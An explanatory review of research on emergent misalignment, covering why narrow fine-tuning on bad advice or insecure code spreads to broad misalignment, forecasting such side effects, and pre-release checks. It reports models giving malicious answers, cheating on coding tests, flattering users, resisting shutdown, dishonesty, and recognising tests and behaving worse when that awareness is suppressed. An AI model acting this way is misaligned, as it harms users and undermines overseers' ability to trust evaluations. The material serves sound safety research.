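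The political results are closer to ordinary practice, because the training data doesn't have to contain mistakes. Graham and colleagues wrote 50 examples of workplace advice in the style of a human-resources consultant, on topics such as hiring and performance reviews. A model fine-tuned on them moved 0.152 to the left on other subjects, about 90% as far as the model trained on left-leaning economics.

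## Why the broad lesson is often easier to learn than the narrow one

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. That narrow rule fits every training example, but models often learn a broader one. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the insecure-code results were published found them highly unexpected. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) add that the survey was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers had committed to its design in advance. They take the experts' failure to predict the results as a sign of how little anyone understands about the inductive biases of language models.

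### Training a model to be bad only at medicine

To find out why models prefer the broad rule, Soligo and colleagues first had to produce a model that had learned the narrow one. Ordinary fine-tuning scores a model only on the training examples, so it costs nothing if the model's answers about cooking or politics change too. The researchers added a cost for such changes. A penalty of this kind generally has the form

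total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + λ × D_KL(P ‖ Q).

Here P and Q are the probabilities that the original model and the fine-tuned model give to each possible answer to a question from outside medicine, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × log[P(y) / Q(y)],

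where the sum runs over the possible answers y. Suppose the original model gives a bored user a kind answer 99% of the time and a cruel one 1% of the time, and fine-tuning changes this to 80% and 20%. The divergence is then about 0.18, using natural logarithms, and the model can lower its total loss by going back to its old answers. If fine-tuning changes nothing outside medicine, the divergence is zero.

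The method produced models that gave bad medical advice but did not give misaligned answers to general questions. Language models can therefore learn the narrow rule, so their inductive bias must be a preference for the broad one.

In an earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the same team trained and compared narrow and broad versions of three kinds of add-on. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The other two were LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights attached to a model whose own weights stay frozen. One had rank 1 and the other rank 32; an adapter's rank limits how many independent directions of change it can make.

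The broad solution was consistently more efficient, meaning that it had a lower loss on the training data. The generally harmful model predicted the bad medical answers better than the model that had specialised in them. Because a larger change to a model can push its answers further, the researchers also accounted for the size of the change, and the broad solution was still more efficient. It was also more stable, keeping more of its performance when they shifted both solutions in other directions.

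A penalty usually raises the loss on the training data, so the difference in loss would prove little by itself. The team therefore took a narrow model, removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data. The model went back to the broad solution. This shows that ordinary training leads away from the narrow rule even when the model already has it, so models don't end up with the broad rule merely because they find it first.

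The broad change can also be very small. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that it can be caused by a single rank-1 adapter, which can make only one kind of change to the part of the network it is attached to. But a model can learn the narrow lesson as well as the broad one. A summary from MATS, a research training programme, describes a model with several rank-1 adapters, of which six contributed to general misalignment and two specialised in the subject of the training data.

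These measurements fit the earlier account of simplicity, in which training favors the rule with the shorter description when two rules fit the data. "Give harmful answers" is shorter than "give harmful answers about medicine and good answers about everything else" if the model already has a concept of harmful answers. Soligo and colleagues found some evidence that it does, since the broad direction influences the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text more than the narrow one does. They don't explain where the concept comes from. The research update lists a related open problem: how a general notion of evil forms during pretraining and why it becomes easier to learn.

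### Villains in the training text

The concept may come from the many characters, real and fictional, in pretraining text. A model that has to predict what they will say next needs some representation of what they are like.

Wang and colleagues looked for such representations inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activity. The researchers trained the autoencoder on pretraining text, so its features reflect what GPT-4o had learned before it was trained as an assistant.

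They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had risen after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each one by adding the feature's direction to the model's activity, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making the answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten features responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The subtraction result is better evidence because it shows that the fine-tuned models were relying on this feature, whereas the search was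 designed to find features that cause misalignment when added.

Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many personas, some of them bad. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the bad ones because they make wrong answers more probable, which lowers the loss. But a persona affects answers on every subject, so the model also changes on subjects that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

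Their reinforcement learning experiment with o3-mini supports this. A score for each reply contains far too little information to describe a new character in detail, so the researchers suspect that training drew on something the model had already learned. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to characters that people use to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, such as "AntiGPT".

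A single evil character doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because several of the ten features concern sarcasm, satire or descriptions of what not to do. Steering with the toxic persona made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did lead to factual errors. The sarcasm features were more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, which fits the absurd answers those models gave. In models trained on subtly wrong advice, a feature for understatement was more active. Wang and colleagues say they have only a limited understanding of how these features combine to produce behaviour.

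### What sort of character would say this?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to everything an AI assistant does. It compares a language model to an author and the assistant to a character the author writes. On this view, training after pretraining selects and refines the character. Each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer to that request, so one can predict what an example will teach by asking what sort of person that would be.

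This works much like the Bayesian rule introduced earlier, except that the hypotheses are characters instead of rules. Suppose the odds are initially 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is honest rather than malicious. Suppose also that a malicious programmer leaves an unmentioned security flaw ten times as often as an honest one. With these invented numbers, each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by ten, so the odds are even after three examples and 1,000 to 1 in favour of malice after six. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, and the odds would not change. This matches the experiment in which training on the same insecure code did little harm when the user had requested it for a class.

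The same reasoning suggests why models often learn the broad lesson instead of the narrow one. A programmer who sabotages code but is kind and honest in everything else would fit the insecure-code data just as well as one who is malicious in general. But such people are presumably much rarer in the training text, so they have a lower prior probability. Likewise, someone who uses nineteenth-century names for birds is more likely to live in the nineteenth century than to be a modern person with one odd habit.

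Marks and colleagues cite other evidence that a model learns its character from all kinds of text it is trained on. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave worse.

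This account's weakness is that it is hard to refute. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed it in its reasoning, then answered that it was incorrect, and then that it was correct after all. No ordinary character talks like this. They explain that the model was trying to portray a consistent assistant and failed, as an actor might with contradictory stage directions. This may be true, but if odd behaviour counts as bad acting, few observations could count against the account. They are unsure how complete it is. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

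### The default persona and the order of training

If an assistant is a character, it matters how firmly training fixes that character. *The Assistant Axis* reports that training moves models towards a particular region of possible personas but ties them to it only loosely. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how changing the default assistant persona affects the other personas a model can adopt.

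One proposed explanation is that a model's default persona influences its behaviour in every context, even when instructions call for a different persona. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the small open model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, without giving it a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before a conversation). When they then explicitly told it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, whereas the original model accepted none. On this account, training in a context close to the default persona changes something that all contexts share, so what the model learns spreads, while training in a context far from the default mainly changes a persona specific to that context.

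To test this, they trained models under 15 different system prompts to show one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, flattering users, cheating on coding tests or reasoning more briefly. With two base models, this made 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how narrow each lesson was by

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

They also measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default before fine-tuning, by comparing the model's average internal activity on 10,000 web texts with and without the prompt. Prompts that moved the model further tended to produce narrower lessons, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four behaviours.

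The researchers then trained models in two stages. When they taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then taught it again under a different prompt, the second lesson's narrowness was 4.8 percentage points instead of 63.5. Some of this drop is expected, since the model had already learned the behaviour. But an earlier lesson about goblins also made a later lesson in flattery broader, reducing its narrowness from 20.7 points to 7.4.

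A further experiment left the target behaviours out of the first stage. The researchers gave a model a prompt that asked for a playful mentor, and trained it to continue web texts as it would with no prompt. This brought the mentor persona closer to the default one. They then taught the model the target behaviours under the mentor prompt. In a control, they instead used the first stage to train one unrelated persona to imitate another.

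| First stage | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: flattery | Narrowness: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor imitates the default | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| One unrelated persona imitates another | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

After the mentor had learned to imitate the default persona, the model cheated as often under other prompts as under the mentor prompt. Goblins spread to other prompts only a little more than before. The control also made flattery less narrow, so additional training in general may explain some of that change. The cheating result is harder to explain that way, because the control made cheating narrower.

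These experiments test how a lesson spreads from one system prompt to another, not from one subject to another, such as from medicine to politics. The measure of persona is also indirect. Zhao and colleagues compare patterns of internal activity, and two prompts could produce similar patterns for reasons unrelated to persona. The two-stage results do show that how broadly a lesson spreads depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the dataset, much as earlier goals persisted in the maze agents.

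### Features that strengthen their neighbours

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't need characters. A network represents far more features than it has units, so it has to store them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Strengthening one feature therefore also strengthens those that overlap with it.

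The mathematics is short. Let h be the model's internal activity, and let u and v be the directions of two features, each of length 1. The strength of the second feature is the dot product v·h. If training adds an amount s of the first feature, the strength of the second becomes

v·(h + su) = v·h + s(v·u).

The last term is s times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.3, raising "bad medical advice" by 10 units raises the neighbouring feature by 3, even if no training example contains anything like that neighbouring feature. If the directions are at right angles, the cosine is zero and the neighbouring feature doesn't change.

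The features that Wang and colleagues found are consistent with this explanation. Their directions were significantly more alike than those of random features, though not identical. This shows that the features overlap, but not that the overlap causes the broad effect.

Overlapping representations could also explain side effects that are hard to attribute to a character. The right-leaning model trained by Graham and colleagues chose "right-hand" options more often when asked about literal directions. Imitating a conservative economist wouldn't obviously explain this preference, but the two senses of "right" could easily share part of their representation.

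On its own, the account does little to explain why the features for bad advice and cruelty should be neighbours. One reason could be that they often occur together in the training text because the same people display both, but that explanation relies on personas again. The account also doesn't directly predict that a user's request for insecure code would make such a difference. It would need the further assumption that the request changes which features training strengthens, for instance "following instructions" instead of "deceiving the user".

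### Spread to similar questions

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the broad effect is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. They collected 822 prompts that people had written to chatbots and that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Using the model as it was before fine-tuning, they calculated each prompt's distance from the training data:

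distance = 1 − cos(a, c).

Here a is the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, and c is the average of a over the training prompts. The model was then fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice, and another model scored how harmful its answers were.

The further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. A developer could therefore predict roughly where to expect misaligned answers. This correlation overstates how predictable the answer to a single prompt is, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of the network where the correlation was strongest. For the datasets of bad advice, but not for insecure code, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended,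 which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

The form of the training data matters as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, for example by making a false claim about blood donation the output of a short program. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. On average, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment than advice versions with the same content. Most test questions ask for advice or opinions, so they are more like the advice versions.

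Even the length of answers can have an effect. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Distance has clear limits as an explanation. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers varied widely, but distance barely predicted this variation. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores of each fine-tuned model predicted it better. That direction is less useful for forecasting, because finding it requires a model that has already had the harmful training.

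Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more easily between subjects than between tasks. They also provide evidence that behavior can spread broadly without the model adopting a villainous character. In their artificial language, each task has two acceptable answers, such as the first or the last step in a sequence. They pretrained a small model on this language, taught it to always give one kind of answer, and then fine-tuned it to give the other kind on one subject. The model began giving the other kind on other subjects too, although neither answer was harmful and the language contained no characters.

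The switch spread furthest on tasks the model had learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model handles such a task the same way for every subject, so a change made for one subject affects the others. If it has learned a task poorly, it may handle each subject differently.

Pretraining also mattered, but mainly for hard tasks. When the researchers raised the share of the second kind of answer in the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100%, the rate at which the switch spread to other subjects rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%.

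These experiments explain how a change can spread but don't predict what the change will be. Similarity to the training data can predict that a model trained on bad medical advice will also give bad financial advice, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code would praise Nazi ideology.

### Where the accounts disagree

If different bad datasets all activate the same general notion of evil, they should change a model in the same way. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different datasets converged on the same direction. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that different narrow tasks also changed the models' weights in similar ways, and that blends of two misaligned models were still coherent and broadly misaligned.

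Li and colleagues show that this convergence has limits. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, while those learned from medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with a cosine of −0.04. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the one learned from insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Bad advice may produce a common direction, but in this model at least, insecure code produces a different one. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their insecure-code models differed most from the rest in behaviour and active features.

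A second disagreement is over whether fine-tuning on bad data gives a model a general evil persona. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that the same internal directions are involved whether a model takes on a bad character through training or through a prompt. If so, a model instructed to be evil should behave much like one fine-tuned on bad data. Li and colleagues compared the two in four models. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models' answers became less harmful as prompts became less like the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When the models were instructed to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply give a model a general evil persona.

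The models varied widely around that average. With the evil instruction, the correlation was −0.66 in Olmo, slightly stronger than after fine-tuning, but +0.69 in Gemma. The comparison counts against a persona that is equally active everywhere, but it doesn't rule out one that appears mainly in contexts resembling the training data, as the dangerous advice about fishing trips did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment.

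Most of these accounts are compatible because they address different questions. Efficiency and stability describe which solution training favors, but they don't explain why. Personas and overlapping features are possible reasons why the broad solution is more efficient, and a persona could itself be a group of overlapping features. Similarity to the training data helps predict where the change will appear. The accounts do conflict over whether the spread of wrong answers depends on what the model has learned about good and bad character.

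The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. Talkie could help test whether a model has to recognise behaviour as bad before it can draw a broad lesson from it. Insecure Python code would mean little to Talkie, so a researcher would need examples of bad behaviour from its own period. If training on those examples misaligned Talkie and training on modern ones did not, that would suggest recognition is necessary. But the modern examples might have no effect simply because they are unlike anything else Talkie had read.

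A better test would use two sets of period advice that are equally familiar to the model. One would contain advice that readers in 1930 knew was harmful. The other would contain advice that many of them accepted but we now know is dangerous, such as drinking radium water, which companies sold as a tonic in the 1920s. If character matters, only the first set should make Talkie malicious on other subjects.

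## Checking for side effects before and after training

Developers often discover a side effect only after a model has learned it, though ideally they would find it beforehand by reading the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives an example. The company had trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents, and then found that this training contributed to dishonesty. It dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which no longer showed the problem in a simulated retail business but fell for scams more easily.

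### Predicting a side effect from the data

The experts surveyed before the insecure-code results did not foresee them, but that was a single case. A much larger test comes from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), by Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley. They collected 6,575 datasets of about 150 questions and answers each. Every dataset makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm, resisting shutdown, answering like someone in the nineteenth century or recommending academic careers.

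The researchers scored each dataset in three ways. One of these, elicitation, measures how strongly the data produces the behaviour. To measure it, they fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the dataset and asked it 75 to 96 questions designed to give the behaviour a chance to appear. Claude Opus 4.8 then scored each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how clearly it showed the behaviour. A dataset qualified if its average score was above the 95% confidence interval for the original model and at least three answers showed some sign of the behaviour.

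Naturalness measures how much a dataset looks like ordinary fine-tuning data. A language model picked the more realistic dataset from each pair, and the researchers turned its choices into ratings like those used in chess.

To measure surprise, they had three frontier models read each dataset and choose which of the eight behaviours it would cause. The surprise score is the share of models that chose wrongly. All three were wrong for 20% of the datasets. The researchers set no minimum for naturalness or surprise, so the collection contains obvious datasets as well as subtle ones.

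They then tested people on 64 of the datasets. After excluding four participants who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 machine-learning researchers. Many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. In the main scoring, any of these counts as correct, so a random guess would be right half the time.

| What counts as correct | Chance | Researchers | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
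| Any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behaviour it was selected for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The 86% is less impressive than it looks because when the frontier model missed the selected behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets cause. Giving that answer every time, without reading the data, would score about 67%, which is higher than the human researchers scored. Ye and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on their data simply makes the small model engage with questions about shutdown instead of giving a standard disclaimer. The stricter scoring is more informative, and the frontier model still does much better than people on it.

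The participants spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and saw only ten examples unless they asked for more, so a careful audit might do better. Their accuracy fell from 24 to 5 points above chance as the surprise score rose, which suggests that people and models have trouble with many of the same datasets.

These numbers don't measure how often ordinary data has side effects, because the researchers searched for datasets that do. The participants also knew that each dataset caused at least one of eight listed behaviours. A developer has no such list and may be looking at data with no side effects. The study did not measure how often people would raise a false alarm.

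The threshold for elicitation was also low. Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary fine-tuning data meets it for some behaviours, so some of the original side effects may be no larger than those of routine fine-tuning. In a revised collection of 6,915 datasets and 18 behaviours, a dataset must also score at least three standard deviations above the average for 40 models trained on ordinary data.

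Most of the effects extend beyond one small model. When the researchers trained five other models on the datasets, 72% of the datasets affected all five. The effects that were hardest to predict also depended most on the model. Of the datasets whose effect all the frontier models had predicted, 84% affected all five, compared with 53% of those whose effect none had predicted.

### Forecasting whether a particular model will change

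A developer usually needs to know whether a given dataset will make a given model worse in a given way. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns this into more than 5,000 yes-or-no questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour. The answer is "yes" if fine-tuning on the dataset increases the behaviour significantly and by more than harmless data would.

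Frontier models did little better than chance when asked directly whether an effect would occur, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. On a test set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 48.8%. This is compatible with the much better results in the Transluce and Berkeley study, because choosing the most likely effect from a short list is easier than judging whether an effect will occur and be large enough to count.

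Chen and colleagues got better forecasts from a simple statistical model with four inputs:

- how often the behaviour had appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how consistently the new data pushes a model towards it;
- how strongly the data pushes towards bad behaviour of any kind;
- how often the model already showed the behaviour before training.

An AI auditor estimated the second and third inputs by reading samples of the data. The forecaster reached an AUC of 0.80 and was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test, which used new datasets and stronger models than those it had learned from. It relied mostly on the third input.

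A forecast that is wrong three times in ten is too unreliable to replace testing, but it could help a developer decide which datasets to test first. The study measured bad behaviour with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the forecaster's signals to remove suspect examples from a real chat dataset, the resulting models usually did better on those questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in open-ended conversations.

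### Predicting how far a known behaviour will spread

After fine-tuning, a model's behaviour on the training subject can help predict its behaviour on other subjects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users. They trained on one subject at a time, such as medicine, and measured how often the behaviour appeared on that subject and on others, such as cooking. They repeated this with many training settings, including learning rates (the size of each weight adjustment) from 0.00000001 to 0.01.

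For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The developer gets α and β from models it has already tested on both subjects. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.8, a new model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time should give unsafe cooking advice about 31% of the time, and one at 84% on medicine should be at about 62% on cooking.

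The lines fitted well for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, with an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is partly because the wide range of learning rates produced some models that learned almost nothing and others that learned the behaviour thoroughly. In a harder test, which predicted results for a model left out of the fitting, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B departed sharply from the pattern, with a slope from extreme sports to medicine of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The study's listed settings include only one random seed, so it does not show how much a prediction would vary between runs that differ only in their seed.

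Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so these settings reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by weakening what the model learned about the training subject. The choice of layers to train made more difference. The slope from medicine to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Flattery spread almost completely in both cases.

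This method can't predict a behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

### Testing cases where the rules disagree

Testing a trained model should start with the rival rules that an audit of the data has identified. A randomly held-out test set has the same gaps as the training data, so the tester has to create the missing cases, such as trivial messages from managers or CoinRun levels with the coin moved.

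Anthropic applied this idea to Claude's constitution, its document describing how its models should behave. Its staff identified 40 areas where the constitution calls for different behaviour from that of a generic, well-behaved model. Another AI model then built scenarios that forced Claude to choose between the two, producing about 1,000 conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 scored as well as or better than three other Claude models on all 15 measures. Claude Opus 4.7 did the grading, however, and Anthropic notes that a grader may favour a model that reasons as it does.

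A pass is good evidence that the model does not follow the rival rule the cases were designed to expose, at least in similar situations, but it is no evidence about rivals the tester never considered. A model can also easily pass while following the wrong rule if the cases fill only one of the gaps in the training data. For example, a mail sorter with the rule "urgent content or a manager" handles every urgent message from junior staff correctly, and its mistake shows up only on trivial messages from managers.

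Small tests can also miss rare failures. If a model fails on a share *p* of such cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent cases without a mistake is

(1 − p)^n.

With a failure rate of 3%, a model still has about a 5% chance of passing 100 cases in a row.

### Asking questions far from the training subject

The next check looks for changes that nobody predicted, so it has to cover many subjects and measure many behaviours. Anthropic runs this kind of check on each major model. For Opus 4.8, AI investigators ran about 2,600 sessions based on roughly 1,300 scenarios, and a separate model scored the results on several dozen measures. The investigators could invent users and tool results, or rewind a conversation and try again.

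A model that passes these checks rarely shows the measured behaviours in the situations tested. The checks can still miss behaviour that appears only in a particular context, such as the dangerous advice that Dubiński and colleagues' model gave about fishing trips. Some test questions should therefore cover subjects far from the training data but share its format or wording. It also helps to ask the same questions of a model fine-tuned on ordinary data, because Ye and colleagues found that routine fine-tuning changes some behaviours too.

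Weak training can also cause false passes. If a model has barely learned a behaviour on the training subject, Mukherjee and colleagues' lines predict that the behaviour will be rare elsewhere too. Longer training on the same data could make it common in both places, so the developer has to repeat the check after any further training.

### When a model can recognise a test

Both of these checks assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. A model could have learned either "behave well" or "behave well when this looks like a test", and a test that the model recognises cannot show which, because both rules lead to the same behaviour there.

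Claude Opus 4.8 can often recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked it to distinguish records of real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. In an Anthropic experiment, the model rated how likely each session was to be a test. It easily separated fully simulated sessions from 89 real ones, but had more trouble with sessions that began with a long stretch of real work and continued on an isolated computer with working tools.

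A model that can recognise a test when asked may still behave the same way in one. To check for a difference, Anthropic suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with being tested and ran 200 scenarios. Bad behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, rose moderately. Suppressing unrelated patterns as a control usually caused a smaller increase. The intervention also made the model's answers generally worse, so it's hard to say how much of the increase came from removing its awareness of the test.

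The model's written reasoning does not always show when it is thinking about being graded. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a method for translating the model's internal activity into words found signs that it was considering how a grader would judge it, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. The method is preliminary, and Anthropic does not yet trust it to give precise rates.

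These results make a good score in an obviously artificial scenario weaker evidence of safety, and they are a reason to prefer tests built from real sessions. They don't show that Opus 4.8 passed its safety tests by behaving well only when watched.

### Repeating the training with different random seeds

The tests described so far could all have used a single trained model, but side effects can vary from one training run to the next. The behaviour of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers varied between runs, and some of Ye and colleagues' datasets did not reproduce their effect when the researchers trained on them again.

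The formula for test cases also applies to training runs. If a dataset causes a side effect in 20% of runs, a developer who trains one model has an 80% chance of missing it. With five runs the chance falls to 33%, and it takes 14 runs to bring it below 5%. Training 14 times is affordable for a small fine-tuning job but not for a frontier model.

If every copy passes, the good result is probably not due to luck in a single run. But the copies may still have learned the same wrong rule, especially if they start from the same pretrained model, because changing the fine-tuning seed does not change that model.

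This check also measures the reliability of the training method, not the safety of one particular copy, so a model retrained before release needs its own tests. If the developer trains ten copies and releases the one with the best score, that score probably overstates how safe the copy is. Testing it on a new set of questions would give a fairer score.

### Comparing internal activity before and after training

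The last check can reveal what a model was trained on without relying on the right test question. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 unrelated web texts before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activity in a middle layer for the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each text and calculated the average change at each position:

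δ = average of (activity after fine-tuning − activity before).

One way to interpret δ is to convert it into the words it makes most likely. Another is to add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answers an ordinary request. With this addition, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for something unrelated. Another model, which had learned a preference for cats from training data containing only numbers, repeatedly mentioned cats in its answers.

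The researchers gave these results to an AI agent, which could also ask the models up to five questions. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. The best agent without the internal results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with these results had more trouble identifying details, scoring at least four out of five for only 30% of the models. For models trained on bad advice, naming the subject of the advice counted as identifying the broad aim, so the 91% does not mean that the agent could predict emergent misalignment.

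Developers can use a clear trace to decide which subjects to test more closely, but they can conclude much less from the absence of a trace. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting, since a model trained only on cake recipes can reduce its loss by always leaning towards cakes. The broad training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

A developer who fine-tunes on a mixture of data could get a false pass from both checks. When the researchers added one part of ordinary web text to ten parts of documents containing false facts, the traces became much weaker. With equal parts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. The models still learned the false facts to some extent, although one of the three learned them noticeably less well. Mixing can also hide misaligned answers to standard questions, as Dubiński and colleagues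 found.

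## Tracing unwanted behaviour back to the training that caused it

When these checks miss a side effect and it reaches users, the developer has to trace it back to the part of training that produced it. This is difficult because a released model has gone through many stages of training, and the next version usually changes several of them at once. In spring 2026, OpenAI described in detail how it found the source of a harmless verbal habit, and Anthropic reported in a few sentences that it had removed training that contributed to dishonesty. Outside tests give some idea of what Anthropic's change made worse.

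### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's GPT-5 models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company first saw the pattern clearly after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users were complaining that the model was overfamiliar, so staff looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

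With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the increase was larger, and a second analysis found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and one of these, called Nerdy, used a system prompt that described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". For M mentions in R responses, the two rates compare as follows:

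Nerdy rate / rate elsewhere = (0.667M / 0.025R) / (0.333M / 0.975R) ≈ 78.

The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response elsewhere.

OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. The ratio is strong evidence that the habit was concentrated under the Nerdy prompt, but it doesn't prove that training under that prompt caused it. The prompt asks for playful language, so a model might mention more goblins under it without any special training. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. Either could explain a high ratio, but neither easily explains why goblins became more common from one model to the next.

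That growth made the investigators suspect the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions. For each task in reinforcement learning, they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare the model's answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately, because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

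Both sets of answers responded to the same tasks, so a difference in subject can't explain the higher scores. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it measures the consistency of the preference but not its strength. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and that may have raised their scores. An investigator could check by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the answer. In either case, training would have made goblins more common, because it reinforces whatever high-scoring answers have in common.

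### How the habit spread beyond one personality

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The absolute increases could still be very different. If mentions per 100,000 responses rose from 78 to 156 with the Nerdy prompt and from 1 to 2 without it, both rates would have doubled.

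The company took this parallel rise as evidence that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to everything else. But some other part of training could also have raised both rates by making goblins more common everywhere. The audit is evidence against that explanation, because no other reward stood out in the same way. A direct test would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and check whether the rise disappeared, but the published account includes no such run.

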